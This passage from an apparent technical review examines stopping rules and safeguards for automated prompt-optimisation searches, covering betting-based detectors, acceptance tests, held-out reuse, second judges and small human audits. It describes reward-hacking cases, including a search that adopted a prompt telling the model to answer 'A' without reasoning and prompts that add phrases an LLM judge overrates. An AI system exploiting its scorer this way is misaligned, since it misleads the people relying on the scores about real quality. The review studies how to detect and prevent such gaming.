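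To keep the chance of a false alarm within 40 rounds below 5%, the company could set $\delta$ to 0.05/40, or 0.00125. This raises the threshold from 20 to 800, but the delay is moderate because wealth grows by multiplication. If every candidate tied with the incumbent on all 200 tickets, the alarm would come after seven rounds instead of four. Saha and Ramdas also describe a version that gives less weight to later starting points, which limits the chance of a false alarm however long the run.

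The guarantee depends on a demanding condition. Greedy acceptance never lowers the incumbent's score on the selection set, so if every candidate had an expected gain of 1 point, that score would rise by at least 1 point per round on average. From a start of 84%, this could continue for at most 16 rounds before reaching 100%, so the expected time of 20 rounds is partly hypothetical. The limit on early false alarms is more useful because it only requires the gains to have continued up to the round in question.

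A search can also be worth continuing when the average candidate is bad. If nine rewrites each lose 3 points and the tenth gains 10, the loop rejects the first nine and keeps the tenth, gaining an average of one point per round. But the average candidate loses 1.7 points, so the detector would signal a stop. On TREC, for example, Hu and Tang's later rewrites lowered accuracy on average, yet later rounds roughly doubled the first round's gain for the Qwen2.5 models. A detector that monitored all of those rewrites could have stopped the search after the first few rounds and lost about half the improvement.

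### Reusing the same tickets

The proof requires the paired outcomes within a round to be independent once the loop has written the candidate. This can hold without new tickets in every round. If the company treats its tickets as fixed, the only remaining randomness is in the task model's replies, so independent replies satisfy the assumption. But the guarantee then covers only the expected gain on those tickets, and the company wants to know the gain on future ones.

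The difference is large on a small set, where Hu and Tang's lock-in can make the detector's alarm misleading too. A better prompt with a true pass rate of 80% would measure, on average, 7.5 points worse than candidate A's lucky 14 passes out of 16. A few such candidates would build up wealth against the search. The resulting alarm would be correct about the 16 tickets, even though the search had not run out of real improvements.

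The size of the set also determines how quickly the detector can react. On a plateau where every ticket ties, Yin and colleagues estimate the number of rounds to an alarm as

$$T_{\text{need}}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n\ln(1+\lambda\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and the largest bet, the wait is 4 rounds for 200 tickets, 7 for 100 and 38 for 16. Raising $\varepsilon$ shortens it, but also means being willing to give up larger improvements.

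Even these figures are optimistic when candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, because equally good prompts usually disagree on some tickets. Suppose each candidate wins 10 of the 200 tickets and loses 10. At the largest bet, a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.505 × 1.505, or 0.76, so these disagreements would shrink wealth. The best bet size is about 0.1, at which wealth grows by only about 10% per round and takes roughly 30 rounds to reach 20. The detector reacts within a few rounds mainly when candidates are worse than the incumbent.

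### Stopping rounds and test accuracy

Yin and colleagues' main experiments use SkillOpt with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. They repeated the tests on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, and GSM8K with Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.6 Luna. The full budget was 40 rounds and the selection sets had 200 items, except on OfficeQA, where the model uses tools to answer questions about documents. OfficeQA had a budget of 16 rounds and a selection set of 24 items.

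| Task and model | Alarm round | Prompt returned from round | Tokens saved | Seed accuracy | Returned prompt | Full run | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, DeepSeek | 4 | 1 | 91.6% | 77.21% | 82.43% | 82.00% | +0.43 (−1.10 to 1.96) |
| SearchQA, Qwen | 12 | 8 | 75.3% | 66.36% | 73.14% | 72.93% | +0.21 (−1.45 to 1.88) |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 2 | 68.9% | 69.79% | 80.07% | 81.07% | −1.00 (−2.08 to 0.08) |
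| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 4 | 1 | 89.8% | 84.00% | 97.40% | 98.20% | −0.80 (−1.91 to 0.31) |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 8 | 1 | 84.5% | 78.80% | 94.20% | 95.80% | −1.60 (−3.35 to 0.15) |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 1 | 92.6% | 24.40% | 94.60% | 95.80% | −1.20 (−2.86 to 0.46) |
| OfficeQA, DeepSeek | 8 | 4 | 48.4% | 14.53% | 32.56% | 33.72% | −1.16 (−8.72 to 6.39) |

The accuracies are for test questions that the search never used. The savings are large, and on SearchQA with DeepSeek the early prompt did as well as the one from the full run. Yin and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not clearly fall, because every interval includes zero. But on GSM8K all three models lost accuracy, by 1.2 points on average. If the three comparisons are independent, a 95% interval for this average runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. Stopping early probably did reduce accuracy there, though many users would accept a loss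 of that size to save 85 to 93% of the tokens. The OfficeQA result is much less certain. With 172 test questions, the interval includes a loss of 8.7 points, nearly half of the full run's improvement over the seed.

These results don't show that long searches do harm. The full runs ended with prompts that were about as good as the early ones or slightly better, so the benefit of stopping early was lower cost. The intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and repeating the searches could also change the rounds at which they stop.

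On SearchQA, the alarm stopped the search at round 4 with DeepSeek, 10 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 12 with Qwen. A four-round cap would have ended the Qwen search before round 8, which produced the returned prompt. On GSM8K, however, the returned prompt came from the first round with all three models, so a one-round cap would have returned the same prompts and saved even more tokens. Yin and colleagues compare their method with the full budget but not with shorter caps or a patience rule, so the experiments don't show how much the betting improves on a sensible cap.

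The early alarms also depended on candidates that scored below the incumbent. If all 200 items tie in each of three rounds, the wealth reaches at most 19.94, just below the threshold. The alarms at round 4 came from gamblers that had started in round 2, so in each of those searches at least one candidate must have scored below the incumbent. On OfficeQA, the winning gambler had bet on only four rounds of 24 items, and ties alone would have raised its wealth to only 1.6. The candidates in those rounds must have failed at least seven items that the incumbent solved.

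The method gave similar results with GEPA, whose paired outcomes the researchers reconstructed from saved scores. With DeepSeek, the alarm came at round 5 on SearchQA and round 6 on GSM8K, with estimated token savings of 74% and 66%. Test accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full run on SearchQA and identical on GSM8K. Halving SkillOpt's selection set to 100 items moved the alarm from round 4 to round 6 on SearchQA and to round 5 on GSM8K. Varying $\varepsilon$ between 0.002 and 0.05 and $\delta$ between 0.01 and 0.10 moved the alarm between rounds 3 and 10 on SearchQA, but the method returned the same prompt every time.

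On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the score on the selection set rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11. The detector raised no alarm, as it should, but this is only one search, and the size of the selection set may partly explain the result. Both scores are possible with 40 items, and at that size the detector would need 16 rounds of ties to raise an alarm.

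### The search that learned to answer "A"

Yin and colleagues also describe a search that found an exploit. LiveMathematicianBench (LiveMath) consists of multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answers are unevenly distributed over the options. On this benchmark, SkillOpt made a real improvement early and then made little progress for a long period. In round 16 it accepted a skill document that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning, and accuracy on the selection set jumped. The detector had raised its alarm at round 8 and selected the prompt from round 1, so a search that stopped at the alarm would not have reached the exploit.

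*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports another effect of the uneven answers. On 53 of its 124 LiveMath test questions, the correct answer was an option that recurs across the benchmark. One automatically written skill raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 6.6 points on these questions and lowered it by 4.9 points on the other 71, so the average hardly changed. A skill can therefore encode the pattern in the answers while making the model worse at the remaining questions.

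If the correct answers to held-out questions are skewed toward "A" in the same way, a prompt that always answers "A" will score well on them too. This is then scorer error, because the score rewards guessing instead of mathematics. Yin and colleagues state that their detector does not identify reward hacking. It stopped the search because the candidates in rounds 2 to 8 had brought no worthwhile gain, and it would have stopped there even if round 16 would have produced a very good method for solving the problems.

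The timing of the alarm was also lucky. The selection set had only 18 questions, so seven rounds of ties would have raised the wealth to 1.9 at most. The alarm at round 8 was possible only because the candidates failed at least six questions that the incumbent had answered correctly. If the candidates in rounds 2 to 15 had matched the incumbent, the detector would not have raised an alarm before the exploit appeared.

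An exploit that brings early, steady gains would defeat this method just as it defeats a patience rule. Suppose each new candidate adds a phrase that the judge overrates, and so wins 4 of the 200 tickets and loses none. Every round then cuts a gambler's wealth to about 17% of what it was at the largest bet, and the detector raises no alarm while the phrases keep raising the score. When the proposer runs out of phrases, the detector stops the search and returns the last prompt from before the gains ended, which contains all the phrases. A single large exploit in round 1 would have a similar effect, because the method would keep it as an improvement.

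### Testing each acceptance

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies the same betting technique to each decision to accept a candidate. Yin and colleagues assume that the search is worthwhile until the evidence shows otherwise, whereas *PACE* starts by assuming that a candidate is no better than the incumbent.

PACE goes through the selection items one at a time and ignores ties. If the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so betting on wins doesn't increase wealth on average. Wealth starts at 1, and with the default bet of half the current wealth, each win multiplies it by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 at the default $\alpha=0.05$, and rejects it if the items run out first. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, because seven raise the wealth to only 17.1 and the eighth raises it to 25.6. With one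 loss, it needs ten wins in total.

On a small selection set, even an excellent prompt can't meet this standard. The router company's seed passes 12 of its 16 tickets, so a flawless candidate can win only the other four and reach a wealth of 5.1, and PACE would reject it. When data are scarce, PACE tends to err by keeping the seed, while Yin and colleagues' detector tends to err by letting the search continue.

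PACE has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a fixed candidate that is no better than the incumbent, however often one checks the wealth. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 80 useless candidates could still accept up to four on average. The proof also assumes that each new win or loss has at most a 50% chance of being a win for the candidate, given the earlier ones. This assumption fails when a search picks the best of several candidates before the test, or when it reuses the items from round to round, which Shawn leaves to experiments.

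Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The selection set had 40 items, and another 120 were used only to check decisions. In the first experiment, the seed prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was one large, known improvement among many doubtful edits. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, greedy acceptance made 3.4 changes per run, 42% of which did not improve results on the checking set. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. Both rules gained 57 points. With the largest model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE on both models.

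When Shawn made the planted instruction milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. A lead of eight items on a set of 40 is a 20-point advantage, so it isn't surprising that PACE missed part of a smaller improvement. Shawn also reports that PACE found the planted improvement at every $\alpha$ and set size tested, but those runs used the 57-point improvement, which almost any reasonable test would detect.

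In the second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the model's replies varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement on the checking set. PACE made fewer than one change per run. The greedy changes lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for the smallest model and had no net effect on the largest, so many of them were pointless rather than harmful. These averages come from three runs per model.

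PACE looks less useful in Hu and Tang's experiments, where acceptance tests did not improve whole runs. But Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that a related test did improve whole runs of SkillOpt. SAGE accepts an edit only if its wins significantly outnumber its losses and it breaks few of the items that the incumbent solves. The test can also count a loss as worse than a missed win. When the two are weighted equally, an edit with eight wins and no losses passes, but one with five wins and three losses does not. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models.

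The size of that advantage is less certain than its consistency. On LiveMath, the score rose from 34.15% to 48.78%, but the test may have had only 41 questions, since both percentages are possible with that number. The gain would then be six questions. SAGE also used different loops, models and tasks from Hu and Tang's study, so the results don't show which of these made a strict test helpful.

None of these tests protects against a judge that is wrong. Candidate B would beat the seed on about one ticket in eight and lose on none, so PACE would accept B after about 64 tickets if the company had that many.

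## What can be known without gold labels

Every stopping rule so far uses only the judge's scores, which limits it in a way that better statistics can't fix. Suppose the router company runs two searches in which the judge gives identical scores. The table also shows the staff's ratings, which the company doesn't have.

| Percentage of good replies | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
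| Judge, both searches | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Staff, search with real gains | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Staff, search that exploits the judge | 70 | 75 | 72 | 69 | 66 |

A rule that depends only on the judge's scores has to stop both searches at the same round. Stopping after round 1 loses 15 points in the search with real gains, and stopping after round 4 leaves the other search 9 points below its best. Always stopping after round 3 limits the loss to 6 points. A rule could also choose the round at random, but the probabilities would be the same in both searches. The best random rule (round 4 with probability 5/8, otherwise round 1) loses 5.6 points on average in each search, and no rule based only on the judge's scores can guarantee a smaller average loss. Even unlimited tickets wouldn't help, because the judge would score them all the same way.

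Such pairs of searches can exist because a score leaves out most of what matters about a reply. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. To tell the two searches apart, the company needs a measurement that differs between them or an assumption that rules one out.

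| Measurement | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tickets, same judge | Unused tickets | Luck in the selection set | Errors that the judge repeats |
| A second judge outside the loop | A judge with different errors | Exploits that work on only one judge | Errors that both judges share |
| Disagreement among several judges | Several judges with different errors | Prompts that divide the judges | Shared errors, and which judge is right |
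| Software checks | Requirements that code can test | Broken formats, leaked answers | Most of the content's quality |
| Changes in the replies | Old and new replies to the same tickets | What the new prompt changed | Whether the change is good |

### How a held-out set wears out

Testing on enough new tickets exposes a lucky prompt like candidate A. Outside Wahi's largest test suite, the held-out sets had four to eight cases, and the smallest suites had no held-out cases. Wahi's system gives a warning when the training pass rate rises but the held-out pass rate doesn't. Suppose a new prompt really fixes one case in twenty and breaks none. With eight held-out cases, the held-out pass rate would stay the same about two times in three, and the system would then give a false warning if the training pass rate had risen.

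A held-out set also becomes less reliable with use. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a held-out score is a fair estimate only if the model doesn't depend on the held-out data. Once someone changes a model because of its held-out score, the new model depends on that data.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the danger with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard ranks teams by their scores on hidden labels. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. On average, the kept submissions match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard but would still be right only half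 the time on new questions.

A held-out set wears out much more slowly if its scores never influence the loop. Suppose the company tests 20 incumbents on its 1,000 held-out tickets and uses the results only to decide when to stop and which incumbent to return. The loop would have written the same prompts whatever those tickets were, so the counting argument only has to cover 20 prompts:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20+\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.055.$$

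With 95% probability, the returned prompt's held-out score is less than 5.5 points above its long-run pass rate under the same judge. If all 20 prompts had a true pass rate of 75% and their results were independent, the highest score would be about 2.6 points above 75% on average.

This protection is lost if someone reads the held-out scores, changes the proposer's instructions and runs the search again on the same tickets. Two algorithms from 2015 limit how much a person can learn from a held-out set in this way.

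### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers questions about a held-out set without giving full access to it. The user sets a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. When the company asks about a prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. If the budget is zero, refuse to answer.
2. Calculate the prompt's average score on the selection set and on the held-out set.
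3. Compare the difference between the two scores with $T$ plus random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, return the selection score, which the company already knows.
5. If it is larger, return the held-out score plus random noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

Most answers therefore only confirm that the selection score was about right. The proof uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single data point much affects the answers. According to Hardt, the number of times one can use the held-out set grows roughly with the square of its size. This limit applies only to checks that exceed the threshold, and the number of other checks can grow exponentially.

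The proven guarantee requires far more data than most prompt searches have. Under the settings in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem, keeping every answer within 10 points at 95% confidence takes about 1.1 million held-out items for 20 questions and a budget of one. Thresholdout also works poorly with a small selection set. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 items, scores were so inflated that checking the final prompts would quickly use up the budget.

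The Ladder is simpler. It publishes a score $R$ and changes it only when a new prompt is better by more than a margin $\eta$. If $S(c_t)$ is the held-out score of prompt $c_t$, then

$$R_t=\begin{cases}[S(c_t)]_\eta & \text{if } S(c_t)>R_{t-1}+\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_\eta$ means rounding to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. (Blum and Hardt use error rates, for which lower is better.) With a margin of 2 points, held-out scores of 75.3, 77.1, 78.6 and 77.9 would appear as 76, 76, 78 and 78.

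With a margin of $\eta$, the published score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. This reduces the number of possible sequences of answers, as limiting accepted changes does in a loop. For $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as $(\ln k/n)^{1/3}$, while an ordinary leaderboard's error under the attack with random answers grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's guarantee is still loose for small sets. With 20 submissions and 1,000 tickets, it allows an error of about 30 points even at the best choice of $\eta$.

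A second version of the Ladder computes its margin from the data as $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-item differences between the new submission and the best so far. If two prompts get different results on 10% of 1,000 tickets, the margin is about one percentage point. Requiring this margin is roughly a significance test at the 15% level, though Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly a heuristic.

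Both versions assume that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If five teams at the router company each kept their own Ladder score on the same tickets, the guarantee would require five times as many tickets.

In practice, reusing a held-out set has often done less harm than these bounds allow. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the 3,600 public test items than on the 8,400 private ones. Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Recalculating the rankings with the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest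 attempt clearly beats their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

Hu and Tang's loops with 256 selection items also stayed far below the counting bound. But the Kaggle teams averaged only nine submissions each, so their competition is weak evidence about automated loops that test thousands of prompts.

### A second judge outside the loop

The company can have a different judge score the same replies, at no extra cost for the task model. If $G$ is the staff's pass rate and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two judges' errors, then

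$$S_1-S_2=(G+e_1)-(G+e_2)=e_1-e_2.$$

When two judges score the same outputs, true quality cancels out of the difference between their scores. A difference therefore shows that at least one judge is wrong, but not which one. If both judges make the same error, their scores agree however large the error is. For example, candidate B's pass rate would fall from 87.5% to 75% under a second judge that ignores its opening phrase, which would reveal the problem. But a second judge that also gives higher scores for the phrase would seem to confirm the improvement.

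Judges are more likely to share errors if they come from the same model family, were trained on similar data or use the same marking guide. Wahi describes a judge that gave a software library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. A second model that had learned the same stylistic preferences might well make the same mistake.

GEPA had optimised the research agent's prompts against judges from OpenAI. Lumer and colleagues rescored the results on 12 of their test tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The optimised prompt's gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original judges, so the improvement wasn't just a preference peculiar to OpenAI's models. With 12 tasks, the sizes of both gains are very uncertain.

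One of the researchers also labelled a sample of citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The original judge and Claude each agreed with the researcher on whether the source supported the claim for 36 of 45 citations (80%). Each judge disagreed with the researcher on the other nine, which could be the same nine for both judges or completely different ones. A second judge is useful only if its errors differ from the first judge's, and the company needs some human labels to check this.

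The second judge must also stay outside the search. If the company rejects every candidate that the second judge scores poorly, the search starts to select prompts that exploit both judges.

### Disagreement among several judges

With several judges, the company could use their average or lowest score, or treat disagreement among them as a warning. The table shows three judges' pass rates for the seed, for candidate B, whose phrase only the first judge favours, and for candidate C, whose phrase all three favour.

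| Prompt | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Lowest | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Candidate B | 87.5% | 75% | 75% | 79.2% | 75% | 75% |
| Candidate C | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75% |

Averaging the judges' scores reduces candidate B's advantage, and taking the lowest score removes it, but neither affects candidate C. Adding more judges with the same preference wouldn't help.

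Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both studied ensembles of reward models in 2023. Eisenstein et al. found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models can share errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe these earlier improvements as limited. They tested both the average and the lowest of an ensemble's scores in a different setting, where they repeatedly collected new labels for a model's latest replies, trained a new reward model on them and optimised the model again. The labels came from a larger reward model that served as the gold judgement.

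Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one cycle to the next, but some remained after four cycles in every design tested. New labels therefore made the scorer harder to exploit, which Gao and colleagues had only calculated from a fitted curve. But the company would have to pay for those labels, and the experiment trained a small 410-million-parameter model instead of searching for prompts.

Using the lowest score can also reject real improvements. Wahi reports that one judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. If one of three judges has this weakness, using the lowest score penalises any prompt that leads the assistant to explain things differently. Disagreement among the judges is therefore more useful for choosing which replies a person should read than for stopping the search automatically.

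### Software checks and deliberately bad replies

Some requirements can be checked without a judge. Before accepting a change, Wahi's system limits the number of added examples and the number of edits, searches the new text for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that software can still read the prompt and that the prompt's required output format is unchanged. The model that reviews each change can't overrule these checks.

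The 13 changes that Wahi's system stopped or reversed included six that lowered the pass rate, three that gave instructions to use tools, two that broke the example limit, and one that replaced a marking guide with a placeholder. A person noticed the placeholder, so the automatic checks may have caught fewer than 13. None of these checks can measure whether a well-formed reply gives good advice.

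Wahi also plants canary cases, which no honest agent can pass because no sensible analysis would produce the expected answer. A perfect score therefore suggests that the agent has found the answer key. This detects answer leaks from any source, but candidate B could fail every canary and still exploit the judge on ordinary tickets.

The company could use a similar idea to test the judge. It can pair tickets with replies written for different tickets, which gives it replies that are almost certainly bad without anyone rating them. The judge can then score these replies with and without candidate B's opening phrase. If it passes about half of them with the phrase but hardly any without it, the phrase is affecting the score. The test could miss exploits that work only on plausible replies, because mismatched replies are unusually easy to reject.

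### Changes in the task model's replies

Comparing replies from the seed and the incumbent can also show what a prompt has changed. If the share of replies that open with the same phrase rises from 0.1% to 100%, the company can delete the phrase and have the judge score the replies again. With candidate B, the pass rate would fall from 87.5% to 75% although the advice hadn't changed. Someone still has to decide whether the phrase has any value to customers, which is itself a small gold judgement.

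A large change isn't a sign of damage on its own. The optimised research agent that Lumer and colleagues studied used 32% more tokens per query, mostly because it retrieved more source material, while its reports stayed about the same length. A measure of change that included token use would have flagged this prompt, even though the agent's score on unseen topics improved.

### What a limit on the judge's error guarantees

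The company could also assume that the judge's error stays below a known limit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove what this assumption guarantees in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They study Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between states by choosing actions, with a finite number of each. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates, called its occupancy measure $\eta$, record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a vector in the same space, and a policy's expected reward is the dot product of the two. The proxy reward and the true reward are therefore vectors with an angle between them.

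At first, optimisation moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward, which also increases the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. But the set of possible policies has flat boundaries. When the policy reaches one, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy reward is then at an angle of at most $\varphi+\theta$ to the true reward. The true reward can't fall as long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi\ge\sin\theta$. The search should therefore stop before the first step for which

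$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin\theta\,\|R_1\|.$$

The left side is the gain in the expected proxy reward $J_1$ per unit of distance between the policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$. On the right, $R_1$ is the proxy reward vector without the parts that are the same for every policy. Suppose $R_1$ has length 1 and three successive steps gain 1, 0.8 and 0.4 per unit of distance. A limit of 30 degrees stops the search before the third step, because 0.4 is less than $\sin 30^\circ=0.5$. A limit of 60 degrees stops it before the second, because 0.8 is less than $\sin 60^\circ\approx 0.87$. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, this rule gives the best possible worst-case result on that path.

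Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. Without early stopping, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. More than 80% of the experiments had no fall to prevent, so much of this loss brought no benefit. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the rule may do no better in the worst case than optimising without it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement, which again requires gold labels.

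Part of the geometry applies to prompts. A prompt's average score is the dot product of the probabilities of the possible replies and the judge's scores for them, so the argument about angles holds for any two prompts, even if a rewrite changes every reply. But the guarantee is useless in practice because there are so many possible replies.

Suppose a ticket has only 10,000 possible replies and the judge passes half of them. The seed prompt produces 100 of these with equal probability, and a rewrite produces 100 different ones and gains 10 points. The distance between the two prompts is $\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.14, and the length of $R_1$ is 50. The rule then allows the rewrite only if

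$$\sin\theta\le\frac{0.10}{0.14\times50}\approx0.014,$$

which means an angle of at most 0.8 degrees. If the judge and the staff disagreed about just one of the 10,000 replies, the angle would already be 1.1 degrees. The company would have to reject the rewrite and keep the seed. Real tickets have vastly more possible replies, which makes the condition even stricter.

The ratio in the rule is still a useful warning sign. A rewrite that gains 2 points by changing a few replies can do less hidden damage than one that changes every reply for the same gain.

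### A small gold audit at preset checkpoints

The easiest way to go beyond these signals is to collect a few gold ratings. Before the search starts, the company chooses a random sample of held-out tickets and a few checkpoints, such as rounds 1, 3, 10 and 20. At each checkpoint, support staff rate the incumbent's replies to the sampled tickets without knowing which prompt produced them. They also rate the seed's replies to the same tickets once. If the incumbent hasn't changed since the last checkpoint, the earlier ratings still apply.

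The company should set the checkpoints in advance because an exploit can look like steady progress. If it audits only when the scores look suspicious, it may never audit a search that has found an exploit. It must also keep the ratings and the sampled tickets out of the proposer's input, or the audit will become part of what the search optimises.

Using the same tickets for both prompts makes the comparison more precise. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-ticket differences between their ratings, the standard error of the average difference is

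$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

On the 500 test tasks of Lumer and colleagues, the average difference was 0.079, or 0.247 standard deviations, so $s_d$ was about 0.32. For pass-or-fail ratings, if each prompt beats the other about equally often, $s_d$ is close to the square root of the share of tickets on which their results differ.

| Ratings | $s_d$ | Standard error, 64 tickets | Standard error, 400 tickets |
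|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from Lumer and colleagues | 0.32 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Pass or fail, different results on 10% | 0.32 | 4.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Pass or fail, different results on 20% | 0.45 | 5.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Pass or fail, different results on 40% | 0.63 | 7.9 points | 3.2 points |

Hu and Tang's 64-item audit had a typical error of 5.7 points, about the same as the 20% row. Lumer and colleagues measured a 7.9-point gain. With 64 tasks, that is about two standard errors, so it would be statistically significant in only about half of audits that size. With 400 tasks, it is nearly five standard errors. Their scores came from language models, and human ratings may vary more.

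Testing several checkpoints also makes a misleading difference more likely to appear by chance. With four checkpoints, a cautious company would act only on differences of at least 2.5 standard errors. If the prompts get different results on 20% of tickets, that is 14 points with 64 tickets and 5.6 points with 400. The staff would have to rate at most 320 replies for the 64-ticket audit and 2,000 for the 400-ticket audit. HedgeTune, by comparison, needs gold ratings for candidates across the whole range of scores.

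The company can detect some exploits with even fewer ratings by first rating tickets that the judge failed under the seed and passes under the incumbent. With candidate B, these would be about 125 of the 1,000 held-out tickets. If the staff rate a random 30 of them and none of the replies has become good, the judge's measured gain is almost certainly false. These ratings can't measure the overall change in quality, because they leave out the tickets on which the judge gave both prompts the same result.

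For the two searches at the start of this section, the random audit would show no difference at round 1, when the staff's ratings are equal. At round 2, the true gains over the seed are 10 and 2 points. If the prompts get different results on about 20% of tickets, that 8-point difference is 1.4 standard errors in an audit of 64 tickets and 3.6 in an audit of 400. By round 3, the gains are 15 and −1 points, and even 64 tickets would usually be enough to distinguish the two searches.

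## Whether a fixed cap stays safe when the models change

An audit can show where one search should have stopped. Suppose the router company uses an audit to set a cap of 20 rounds of four candidates. The ratings behind that cap come from one proposer, one task model and one judge, and the company may replace any of them within a few months.

A fixed cap stays suitable only if the useful gain per round, the chance of finding an exploit and the size of the scorer error all stay roughly the same. The table shows how each model replacement can affect them. Its entries are inferred from how the loop works, not from experiments.

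| New part | Useful gain per round | Chance of finding an exploit | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Changes, because it writes different rewrites | Changes, because it may write an exploit more or less often | Same for any given prompt, but the search reaches different prompts |
| Task model | Changes with the room left for improvement | Changes with how readily the model follows the exploiting instruction | Changes, because the judge grades different replies |
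| Scorer | Changes, because it rewards different edits | Changes, because old exploits may stop working and new ones may appear | Can change for every prompt |

When the models change, a fixed cap becomes too high if improvements run out earlier than before or exploits become more common, and too low if the new combination of models needs more rounds to reach the same improvement. Yin and colleagues found different stopping rounds for three task models, which suggests that both can happen.

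### How the risk of an exploit grows

Suppose each candidate independently has a chance $p$ of containing an exploit that the judge prefers. The chance that at least one of $N$ candidates contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance per candidate | 1 round (4 candidates) | 5 rounds (20 candidates) | 20 rounds (80 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 8% | 33% | 80% |

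If a new proposer raises the chance per candidate from 0.1% to 2%, the same cap of 20 rounds goes from fairly safe to very risky. The company would have to cut the cap to a single round to bring the risk back to 8%.

The 80% chance of finding the exploit within 20 rounds depends on candidates being independent, which they may not be. One model writes all four candidates in a round from the same incumbent and the same failures, so an exploit may appear in all of them or in none. If this were always the case, the chance would be 33%. The chance per candidate can also differ between searches. If it is 4% in half of them and zero in the other half, the average is still 2%, but only 48% of searches find the exploit within 20 rounds.

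The chance can also rise during a search. An accepted rewrite may bring the prompt closer to the exploit, or the judge's written criticism may steer the proposer towards it. If the chance is 0.1% for five rounds and 2% for the next fifteen, the total is 71%, although a test of the first five rounds would have suggested little risk. An exploit affects the final prompt only if it wins its round, which is likely under greedy acceptance when the judge gives it a much higher score.

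The number of usable candidates can change with the model that writes them, even under the same cap. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops on TREC, 12 to 20% of rounds had fewer than four usable candidates with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because some rewrites were invalid or duplicates. With a 14-billion-parameter model, every round had four.

### A new proposer

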